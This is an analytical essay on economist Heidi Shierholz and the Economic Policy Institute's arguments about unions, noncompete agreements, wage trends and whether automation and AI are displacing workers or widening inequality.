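A change in who was being counted also affected her claim about the pandemic. The unionization rate rose in 2020 even though the number of union workers fell, and she told the senators that this was due "in large part" to unionized workers having a say in how employers responded. She was more careful in a footnote to her written testimony, where she attributed 46.5 percent of the rise to industries with few union members, such as restaurants, losing the most jobs. The other 53.5 percent came from union workers losing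 fewer jobs than nonunion workers in the same industry, which may or may not have been because they had a say.

### Laffer's case against unions

In May 2022 Shierholz debated Arthur Laffer, an economist who had advised Ronald Reagan and Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to the episode notes for the Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, workers of the world, unite!* (2022), the case for his side was that unions inflate the wages of a privileged few and reduce output by tying pay and job security to seniority instead of skill. Laffer said that unions made inequality worse and that people moved to nonunion states for better jobs. Shierholz replied that unions give workers "countervailing power" against corporations that hold wages down.

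Migration is poor evidence for Laffer's argument, since people also move for cheaper housing and warmer weather. His point about seniority is stronger, and Shierholz's figures on pay are not evidence against it, because a union can raise wages whether or not it makes a firm more productive.

The underlying disagreement is about how much power employers have. If competition already pushes pay up to what workers produce, a union raise has to come at someone else's expense, perhaps that of customers or of workers who are never hired. If employers can pay less than that, a union can raise wages without reducing employment. Shierholz's later testimony on noncompete agreements offers some evidence on this question that doesn't depend on comparing union and nonunion workers.

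### Noncompete agreements and the freedom to quit

A noncompete agreement bars an employee from joining or starting a competing business for some time after leaving. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to ban most of them. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI applauds the FTC's ban on noncompete agreements* called the ability to quit nonunion workers' only leverage. Shierholz defended the ban before a Senate subcommittee that July.

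Shierholz (2024), in *Testimony prepared for the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*, drew on her 2019 study with Alexander Colvin. Using a 2017 survey of private businesses with at least 50 employees, they found that 49.4 percent required noncompetes from at least some workers and 31.8 percent required them from all. They estimated that at least 27.8 percent of workers were bound by one. Among workplaces with average pay below $13 an hour, 29 percent required every worker to sign, though few such workers can know many trade secrets.

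Surveys of workers give a lower figure, about one in five. Shierholz says this is because people sign noncompetes among other paperwork on their first day and forget. That is plausible, but her survey also left out small businesses, which may use noncompetes less.

The best evidence she cited on pay came from Oregon, where Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr found that hourly workers' wages rose by 2 to 3 percent on average after the state banned noncompete agreements for them. If workers had been paid extra for signing, a ban should have lowered their wages. The result suggests that some employers had been paying less than they would have under full competition. This supports Shierholz against Laffer, though it concerns one kind of restriction in one state.

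Defenders of noncompetes say firms will not train people who can leave for a rival. Shierholz called the evidence on training mixed and cited a study in which people who started jobs in states that enforced noncompetes earned less for at least eight years. She added that firms can still protect secrets with nondisclosure agreements, and that California has refused to enforce noncompetes since 1872 without losing its technology industry.

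She also cited estimates that a national ban would add about 8,500 new businesses and 17,000 patents a year, and save at least $74 billion in health care costs over a decade. These estimates are less certain than the wage findings because they scale up results from state law changes to the whole country.

A federal court in Texas set aside the FTC rule three weeks after Shierholz testified. Banning noncompetes also has support on the right. *Ban Noncompete Agreements Nationwide* (2026), a brief from the conservative think tank American Compass, cites her study with Colvin.

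### Pay and prices in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Shierholz appeared before a Republican-led House committee as Congress debated large tax and spending cuts. According to the House Committee on Education and Workforce's *Unleashing America's Workforce and Strengthening Our Economy* (2025), she said that unemployment was 4 percent when Trump took office and had been at or below 4.2 percent for 39 months, the longest such run since the 1960s. After inflation, low, middle and high earners all had higher wages in 2024 than in 2019. She argued that bigger deficits could help a weak economy but would probably slow a strong one. She had used the same reasoning in 2012 to call for stimulus, when the economy was weak.

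William Beach, who had led the Bureau of Labor Statistics under Trump and Biden, told the committee that wages had not kept up with prices. He calculated that workers had regained only about 30 percent of the purchasing power they had lost since mid-2021.

Both could be right, because they started from different dates. Average wages were unusually high early in the pandemic because millions of low-paid people lost their jobs and dropped out of the average. This effect had not fully faded by mid-2021, so Shierholz's starting point of 2019 is fairer. But she did not tell the committee how large the gain was, and a small rise over five years would be little comfort to a family paying much higher rent.

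The recovery also complicates her emphasis on unions. In 2021 she pointed out that wages grew slowly after the Great Recession even when unemployment fell to 3.5 percent. After 2019, low-wage workers did much better, although union coverage was still falling in 2021. EPI's report on 2024, *EPI's fight for multiracial worker power in uncertain times*, attributes these gains to state minimum wage increases, a tight labor market and pandemic policy. That fits her claim that policy shapes pay, but it means low-wage workers can make large gains without a union revival.

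Shierholz also argued for higher pay in the debate about the cost of living. Her recent work at the Economic Policy Institute includes *The missing piece in the affordability debate: Higher paychecks*. On Mishel's estimate, the decline of unions cost the median full-time worker $3,250 a year, which would cover much of any rise in grocery bills. Critics can reply that employers pass higher wages on to customers. Shierholz had anticipated this objection in her testimony on noncompetes, arguing that a ban would raise wages and still lower prices because more firms would compete and workers would move to more productive jobs. A general rise in pay would not necessarily lower prices.

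The list also includes *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*. Her colleague Margaret Poydock cautioned on the labor podcast *America's Work Force* that the regional figures came from small samples. The title attributes the increase to workers' determination, but what happened in 2020 is a reason to check first whether the increase came from jobs shifting toward unionized industries.

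### Labor rules and the statistics agency

EPI also submitted comments on three proposed Labor Department rules about who is responsible for a worker's pay. One covered domestic workers, such as home care aides. Another covered when a company may treat someone as an independent contractor, who has no right to the minimum wage or overtime. The third covered joint employment, in which two companies, such as a hotel chain and the owner of one of its hotels, can both be liable for the same worker's wages.

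Business groups had fought broad definitions of joint employment for years. At the 2021 hearing, the hotel owner Jyoti Sarolia, representing franchise businesses, said that a standard adopted in 2015 had cost the sector $33 billion a year and prevented 376,000 jobs. Committee chairman Tim Walberg cited similar figures in 2025. Both were discussing union law, whereas EPI's comment concerned wage law, but the trade-off is similar. A broad definition makes it harder for a large company to avoid responsibility for underpayment, but also gives it a reason to work with fewer independent owners.

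In August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report. EPI called the firing "undemocratic and economically dangerous" in a statement. Shierholz's missing-worker estimates and much of her work on wages rely on the bureau's surveys. She and Beach had disagreed in February about what had happened to workers' pay, but neither questioned the official data. They would lose that common ground if officials came to fear being fired for reporting bad news.

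### Union money and independence

Union leaders still sit on EPI's board, a tie that critics held against Shierholz in 2014. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, chaired the board in 2024, and Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers was a member. Annenberg Classroom's *Economic Policy Institute* says the unions represented there regularly back Democrats. InfluenceWatch's critical profile, *Economic Policy Institute*, argues that many economists who support EPI's positions are outside the mainstream.

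Unions' share of EPI's funding fell from 27 percent for 2010 through 2014 to 12 percent for 2024, when foundations gave 78 percent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Describing EPI*. Most of the decline came from growth in other funding. Applied to the income in EPI's tax filings, these shares imply roughly $1.6 million a year from unions in 2013 and 2014, and $1.4 million in 2024.

EPI answers the charge of bias by pointing to its rules on research and donors. Its researchers have the final say over their conclusions, and it publishes the names of donors who give $500 or more, unless they ask for anonymity. The top bracket on the 2021 list, $200,000 or more, includes the two largest teachers' unions and the Ford and Gates foundations. The economist Dean Baker, a former EPI employee, objected that NPR called the institute "labor backed" but never called the Peter Peterson Foundation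 "Wall Street backed". The Peterson Foundation gave EPI between $50,000 and $99,999 in 2021.

Baker has a point about consistency, but funding is only part of the objection. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) says it is "beholden to no one", and on the same page lists a strong labor movement among its values. A union has little need to pressure researchers who already share its aims. EPI sends work to outside reviewers from across the political spectrum, which should catch errors. But its authors decide whether to act on the comments, and reviewers do not choose which questions EPI studies.

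Shierholz's own testimony is mixed evidence on whether she chose figures to suit her case. In 2021 she used the adjusted union advantage of 10.2 percent, although the raw gap was nearly twice as large and would have looked more favorable. But in her spoken account of the pandemic she left out the shift between industries, and only her footnotes showed that it explained nearly half of the rise in unionization.

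## Automation, AI and the national data

Shierholz thinks pay depends on bargaining power, and she disagrees with economists who think technology did most to widen the gap between high and low earners. She challenged that explanation in a 2013 paper with Mishel and John Schmitt, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research. She returned to it in 2017, when many news stories predicted that robots would take jobs. EPI has since applied much the same argument to artificial intelligence.

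### How technology could widen pay gaps

According to the older theory, skill-biased technological change, new technology raises demand for educated workers and so widens wage gaps. A firm that installs computers, for example, wants more analysts and fewer filing clerks. The gap also depends on the supply of college graduates. It stays the same if supply grows as fast as demand, and widens if demand grows faster. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz called this a race between education and technology.

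In the early 1980s, low earners fell further behind middle earners. After about 1987 that gap narrowed, even as the gap between middle and high earners kept growing. This did not fit the theory, because if technology made every kind of skill more valuable, both gaps should have kept growing.

David Autor of MIT and several co-authors proposed a newer version, the "tasks framework", to explain this. In their account, computers replace people most easily in routine work, such as that done on assembly lines and in clerical offices. Computers also make lawyers and managers more productive but have little effect on cooks and cleaners. This should cause job polarization, the growth of high-wage and low-wage occupations at the expense of middle-wage ones. Wages should follow the same pattern.

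### The 2013 paper

In *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013) asked whether job polarization could explain rising wage inequality, without taking a strong view on whether jobs had polarized. That explanation requires technology to change the number of jobs in each occupation, those changes to affect pay in the occupation, and occupational pay to affect the overall spread of wages.

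They began by pointing out that middle-wage occupations had been losing ground to higher-wage ones since at least 1950, yet wages grew quickly at every level until the 1970s, and inequality took off only at the end of that decade. Schmitt (2013) argued in a blog post that it is hard to blame a trend that hadn't changed for the change in inequality. This is a good argument against treating the loss of middle-wage jobs as the whole explanation. It is weaker against Goldin and Katz, because in their race between education and technology, inequality can rise even when technology advances steadily, if the supply of graduates grows more slowly.

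Wage growth in the 2000s was harder to explain with the tasks framework. Between 2000 and 2007, low-wage occupations expanded and high-wage ones did not, so under the framework wages should have grown faster at the bottom than in the middle, and at the same rate in the middle and at the top. The Economic Policy Institute's *Job polarization in the 2000s*, also by Schmitt, reports that wages after inflation grew 2.6 percent near the bottom (the 10th percentile), 2.5 percent in the middle and 7.6 percent near the top (the 90th percentile).

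Low-wage service jobs, such as cleaning and food preparation, fit no better. Their wages rose in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat, and fell in the 2000s, when it was growing. They also made up less than 13 percent of employment in 2007, too small a share to drive national trends. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Technological Change and Occupational Trends Do Not Explain Wage Inequality*, all low-wage occupations made up 21.1 percent of employment in 1979, 19.7 percent in 1999 and 20.0 percent in 2007. Shierholz concluded that anyone interested in these workers should study "the factors suppressing their wage growth" instead of counting their jobs.

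The three economists also split wage inequality into two parts:

variance of log wages = variance between occupations + average variance within occupations

The first part measures how far apart the average wages of different occupations are, and the second measures how unequal pay is among people in the same occupation. When workers were divided into more than 250 occupations, the second part accounted for most of the rise in inequality between 1979 and 2007. Movement between occupations can't explain a widening pay gap between the best-paid lawyers and other lawyers, but technology might, for instance by letting a few lawyers handle far more work. The paper conceded that technology could be behind the changes in wages in some way that the tasks framework missed.

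Dylan Matthews criticized the paper on Wonkblog, a Washington Post policy blog. According to Schmitt, Matthews focused on the paper's treatment of the 1990s, when the tasks framework works best. Schmitt agreed that wages in the 1990s had roughly followed the predicted pattern, and left the argument about jobs in that decade for later. He replied that Autor's own charts showed no polarization in the 2000s. That answers anyone who used polarization to explain current inequality, but it doesn't answer Matthews's objection. Schmitt also suggested that a framework that fails in one decade is probably unhelpful for earlier ones, but that doesn't follow.

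Autor soon agreed about the 2000s. In a paper for the Federal Reserve's 2014 conference at Jackson Hole, he found no relative growth between 1999 and 2007 in the best-paid fifth of occupations. Mishel welcomed this in the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*. But Autor still held that computers had contributed strongly to the loss of middle-wage jobs. He explained that pay in low-wage jobs had not risen because so many people can do them, and that better-educated workers who can't find professional work add to the competition. He expected wages to follow employment only in tight labor markets, which is close to Shierholz's emphasis on weak demand. Mishel replied that competition for low-wage jobs cannot explain why pay diverged so much within occupations.

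### Looking for robots in productivity and investment

In 2017, Mishel and Shierholz made the much broader claim that robots are not causing mass joblessness, wage stagnation or growing wage inequality. Their short article for the Economic Policy Institute, *Robots, or automation, are not the problem*, tested whether automation was speeding up at all, whereas the 2013 paper had tested one theory of wages.

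To replace workers, employers have to buy equipment and software. If the replacement works, they produce the same output with fewer hours of labor. Faster automation should therefore speed up both investment and labor productivity, which is output per hour of work. Mishel and Shierholz checked both using data compiled by John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

| Average growth per year | 1973–1995 | 1995–2002 | 2002–2007 | 2007–2016 |
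|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| All capital investment | 3.8% | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Information equipment | 12.9% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Software | 16.4% | 16.3% | 6.5% | 4.2% |

Growth slowed on every measure after 2002, as fear of robots was building. The pessimists' view also fits poorly with the late 1990s, when technology spread quickly but unemployment was low and wages rose for workers at all levels.

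The same data also provide some support for the theory of skill-biased technological change. Investment in information equipment grew by 10.6 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, then grew faster in the period when inequality began to rise. The theory predicts this timing, though the timing doesn't prove that computers caused the inequality.

Shierholz defended the argument alone in July 2017, in Marketplace's *The threat of robots may be a distraction from other economic issues*. She said that she was "usually the most pessimistic person in the room" but was not worried about robots, because automation was not showing up in the data. One person with an excavator can dig a ditch that once took many people hours. That increase in output per hour of work is productivity growth, which was then at its lowest since the Second World War.

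Her interviewer, David Brancaccio, suggested that the statistics might be missing the growth. Shierholz answered that output is hard to measure and the official figures could be off a little in either direction, but that measurement problems were not causing the low numbers. She gave no evidence in the short radio interview, but there is good reason to think she was right. A constant error would lower measured growth equally in every period, so to explain the slowdown, the official figures would have to understate annual growth by about two percentage points more after 2007 than in the late 1990s.

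A more serious problem for her test is that new technology can take years to affect the national data. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Robert Solow: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity ..." Productivity growth more than doubled after 1995. Shierholz's figures are strong evidence that automation was not displacing large numbers of workers in the decade to 2016, but they could not show what would happen later.

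### Why national averages can hide local losses

Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University compared commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, across the country. Between 1990 and 2007, employment and wages did worse in zones whose industries used many robots than in those whose industries used few.

A comparison between places shows only that one did worse than another, so estimating the national effect requires a model. Robots in Michigan, for example, may make cars cheaper and leave buyers in Texas with more to spend on local services. Acemoglu and Restrepo's preferred estimate was that robots lowered the share of working-age people with a job by 0.34 percentage points. The upper end of their range was a loss of 670,000 jobs.

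Shierholz's colleagues replied in the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017). They accepted the local estimates as high-quality work but called the assumptions behind the national ones unrealistic. Even at face value, they pointed out, a loss of 670,000 jobs over 17 years is about 40,000 a year, and Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves thought trade with China had eliminated three times as many. Investment in other information technology was associated with either no change or an increase in local employment. The best-known evidence against Shierholz is therefore compatible with most of what she said about the total number of jobs.

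In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 percent of the change in the US wage structure since 1980 to automation lowering the relative pay of people who did routine work in fast-automating industries. Their result directly contradicts the claim that automation is not a cause of inequality. The 2013 finding that inequality grew mostly within occupations doesn't refute it, because they compared groups of workers defined by traits such as age, sex and education rather than by occupation.

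Both sides' numbers can be right at once. Suppose that over ten years machines take over the work of 2 percent of all workers, and that everyone displaced finds a new job that produces a third less than the old one. The machines maintain the old output and the workers' new jobs add two-thirds as much again, so total output rises by about 1.3 percent. That adds 0.13 percentage points to annual productivity growth, too little to notice beside a slowdown of two points. Unemployment does not change. Yet one worker in fifty now has a job worth much less, and if most of them had done the same kind of work, that group's wages have fallen sharply.

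Shierholz's test is therefore much better at ruling out mass joblessness than harm to particular groups. At the end of the Marketplace interview, Brancaccio joked that he would call her if Siri or Alexa took his job, and she told him there would be "another good job somewhere else". EPI was less optimistic in its own report, writing that education and training had failed to help displaced manufacturing workers over the previous few decades.

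### EPI's case on artificial intelligence

EPI has published a good deal on AI by other economists since Shierholz became its president. In the main statement, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that technology mostly determines how fast the economy grows, while policy and bargaining power determine who gets the gains. In their view, employers with too much power can use AI to speed up work or hold down pay, but the root of the problem is that power.

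Their example is hiring software, which many employers in the mid-2010s programmed to reject anyone who had been out of work for more than six months. A ban on this practice, like retraining after 2008, would only have changed who got the scarce jobs.

Bivens and Zipperer admitted that AI might be the technology that finally harms most workers, but saw no evidence of this yet. That September, *Federal AI legislation* (Oakford, Bivens and McNicholas, 2024) reviewed the bills before Congress. The Economic Policy Institute's *In the age of AI, new report explains how policymakers can empower workers* summarized their view that AI was "highly unlikely to lead to mass joblessness", though its use at work had been associated with discrimination and unsafe conditions.

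At a webinar in May 2026, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) still described its level of alarm as "pretty low" until proven otherwise. Asked what to do if that proved wrong, the speakers said that ownership would have to be redistributed, since the gains would go to whoever owned the AI. Yet about a week earlier, EPI had led a letter to Congress, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation* (Economic Policy Institute, 2026), which warned that AI could "dramatically impact" the economic stability of working families and called for urgent action. The webinar and the letter are easier to reconcile on surveillance and discrimination, where EPI had always seen risks, than on jobs. In notes for a briefing that year, Bivens wrote that he saw little evidence that job displacement needed specially tailored policies.

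### The 2017 test in 2026

Investment data no longer support the argument as they did in 2017. In the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* (March 2026), Bivens wrote that AI firms' spending on buildings and equipment had accelerated noticeably. He wrote that this spending, together with extra consumer spending by people whose AI shares had gained value, was adding more than a percentage point to GDP growth.

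Much of this money goes into data centers that AI companies build for themselves. This spending shows that investors expect other employers to use AI heavily, but it is a less direct sign of automation than a factory buying robots. It also supports employment in the short run. Bivens judged in *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy* that unemployment would probably be under upward pressure without it. He also noted that profits had taken a smaller share of income in nonfinancial corporations since 2022, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were already shifting income from workers to owners.

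Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. *Will AI Investments Pay Off* (Wells, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, contrasts Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who sees the potential for massive gains, with Acemoglu, who doubts they will be very large. If Acemoglu is right about both robots and AI, Shierholz's test can miss the cases that matter most, because a technology that raises productivity only a little could still displace a particular group of workers while barely changing the national figures.

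Layoff announcements are a more direct measure, but an unreliable one. Fortune (2026) reported that employers blamed AI for 55,000 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5 percent of the total. Partway through 2026, CBS News (2026) reported nearly 50,000 such cuts so far that year, or about 17 percent of the total, mostly in high tech. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspected that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs caused by over-hiring to make them sound like good news. Announcements also miss the jobs that employers never advertise because AI can do the work, and the loss of those jobs would hurt people just starting out.

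### Young workers in exposed jobs

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put the unemployment rate for recent graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026 and thought AI might be partly responsible for their difficulties. Gould and Fast (2026) examined the question for EPI in *Class of 2026*, part of a series that continues the yearly graduate reports Shierholz used to write.

They cite evidence on both sides. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to follow workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Employment fell more among entry-level workers in those occupations than among their older colleagues or workers in less exposed occupations, especially where employers use AI to automate work rather than assist workers. Tyler Atkinson and a co-author at the Dallas Fed found that the declines came from a lack of hiring, not layoffs.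 Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found no fall in employment in the most exposed occupations, and found that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than before.

Gould and Fast then made their own comparison of young workers, using a score for exposure to AI on which the average occupation is zero. Graduates aged 22 to 27 averaged 1.00 and young workers without a degree averaged −0.61. Unemployment rose by a similar amount in both groups over two to three years, though graduates should have fared worse if AI were behind the weak job market. Gould and Fast blame a general fall in hiring, to rates last seen in 2013 and 2014, when the economy was still recovering from the Great Recession.

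They also looked at the information sector, a likely place to find job losses from AI. It had lost 8.5 percent of its jobs since 2023, but it had grown so fast before then that employment was only 2.0 percent below its 2019 level. The decline looks at least partly like a correction after a hiring boom. The sector employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates.

This is good evidence that AI is not the main reason young people are struggling. It is weaker evidence that AI has not harmed graduates, because unemployment can rise equally in two groups for different reasons. Gould and Fast report that hiring fell less in the industries where graduates tend to work, and most in leisure and hospitality, which employs many more young people without degrees. Yet unemployment rose about as much among graduates as among young people without degrees. AI could account for some of the rise among graduates,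 but so could the growing share of them looking for work, which Gould and Fast also found.

The payroll study comes closer to measuring the effect in dispute because it compares younger and older people in the same occupation. But employers worried about the economy usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off, so newcomers suffer first in any slowdown. The comparison with occupations less exposed to AI helps rule out a slowdown as the cause, unless those occupations avoided it for some other reason, such as employers not having over-hired for them after the pandemic.

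Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. Better official data would help. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, explains that federal surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI, and do not link the answers to outcomes for the firms' workers. Without that link, the Current Population Survey can show that young graduates in occupations exposed to AI are losing ground, but not whether their employers had adopted it.
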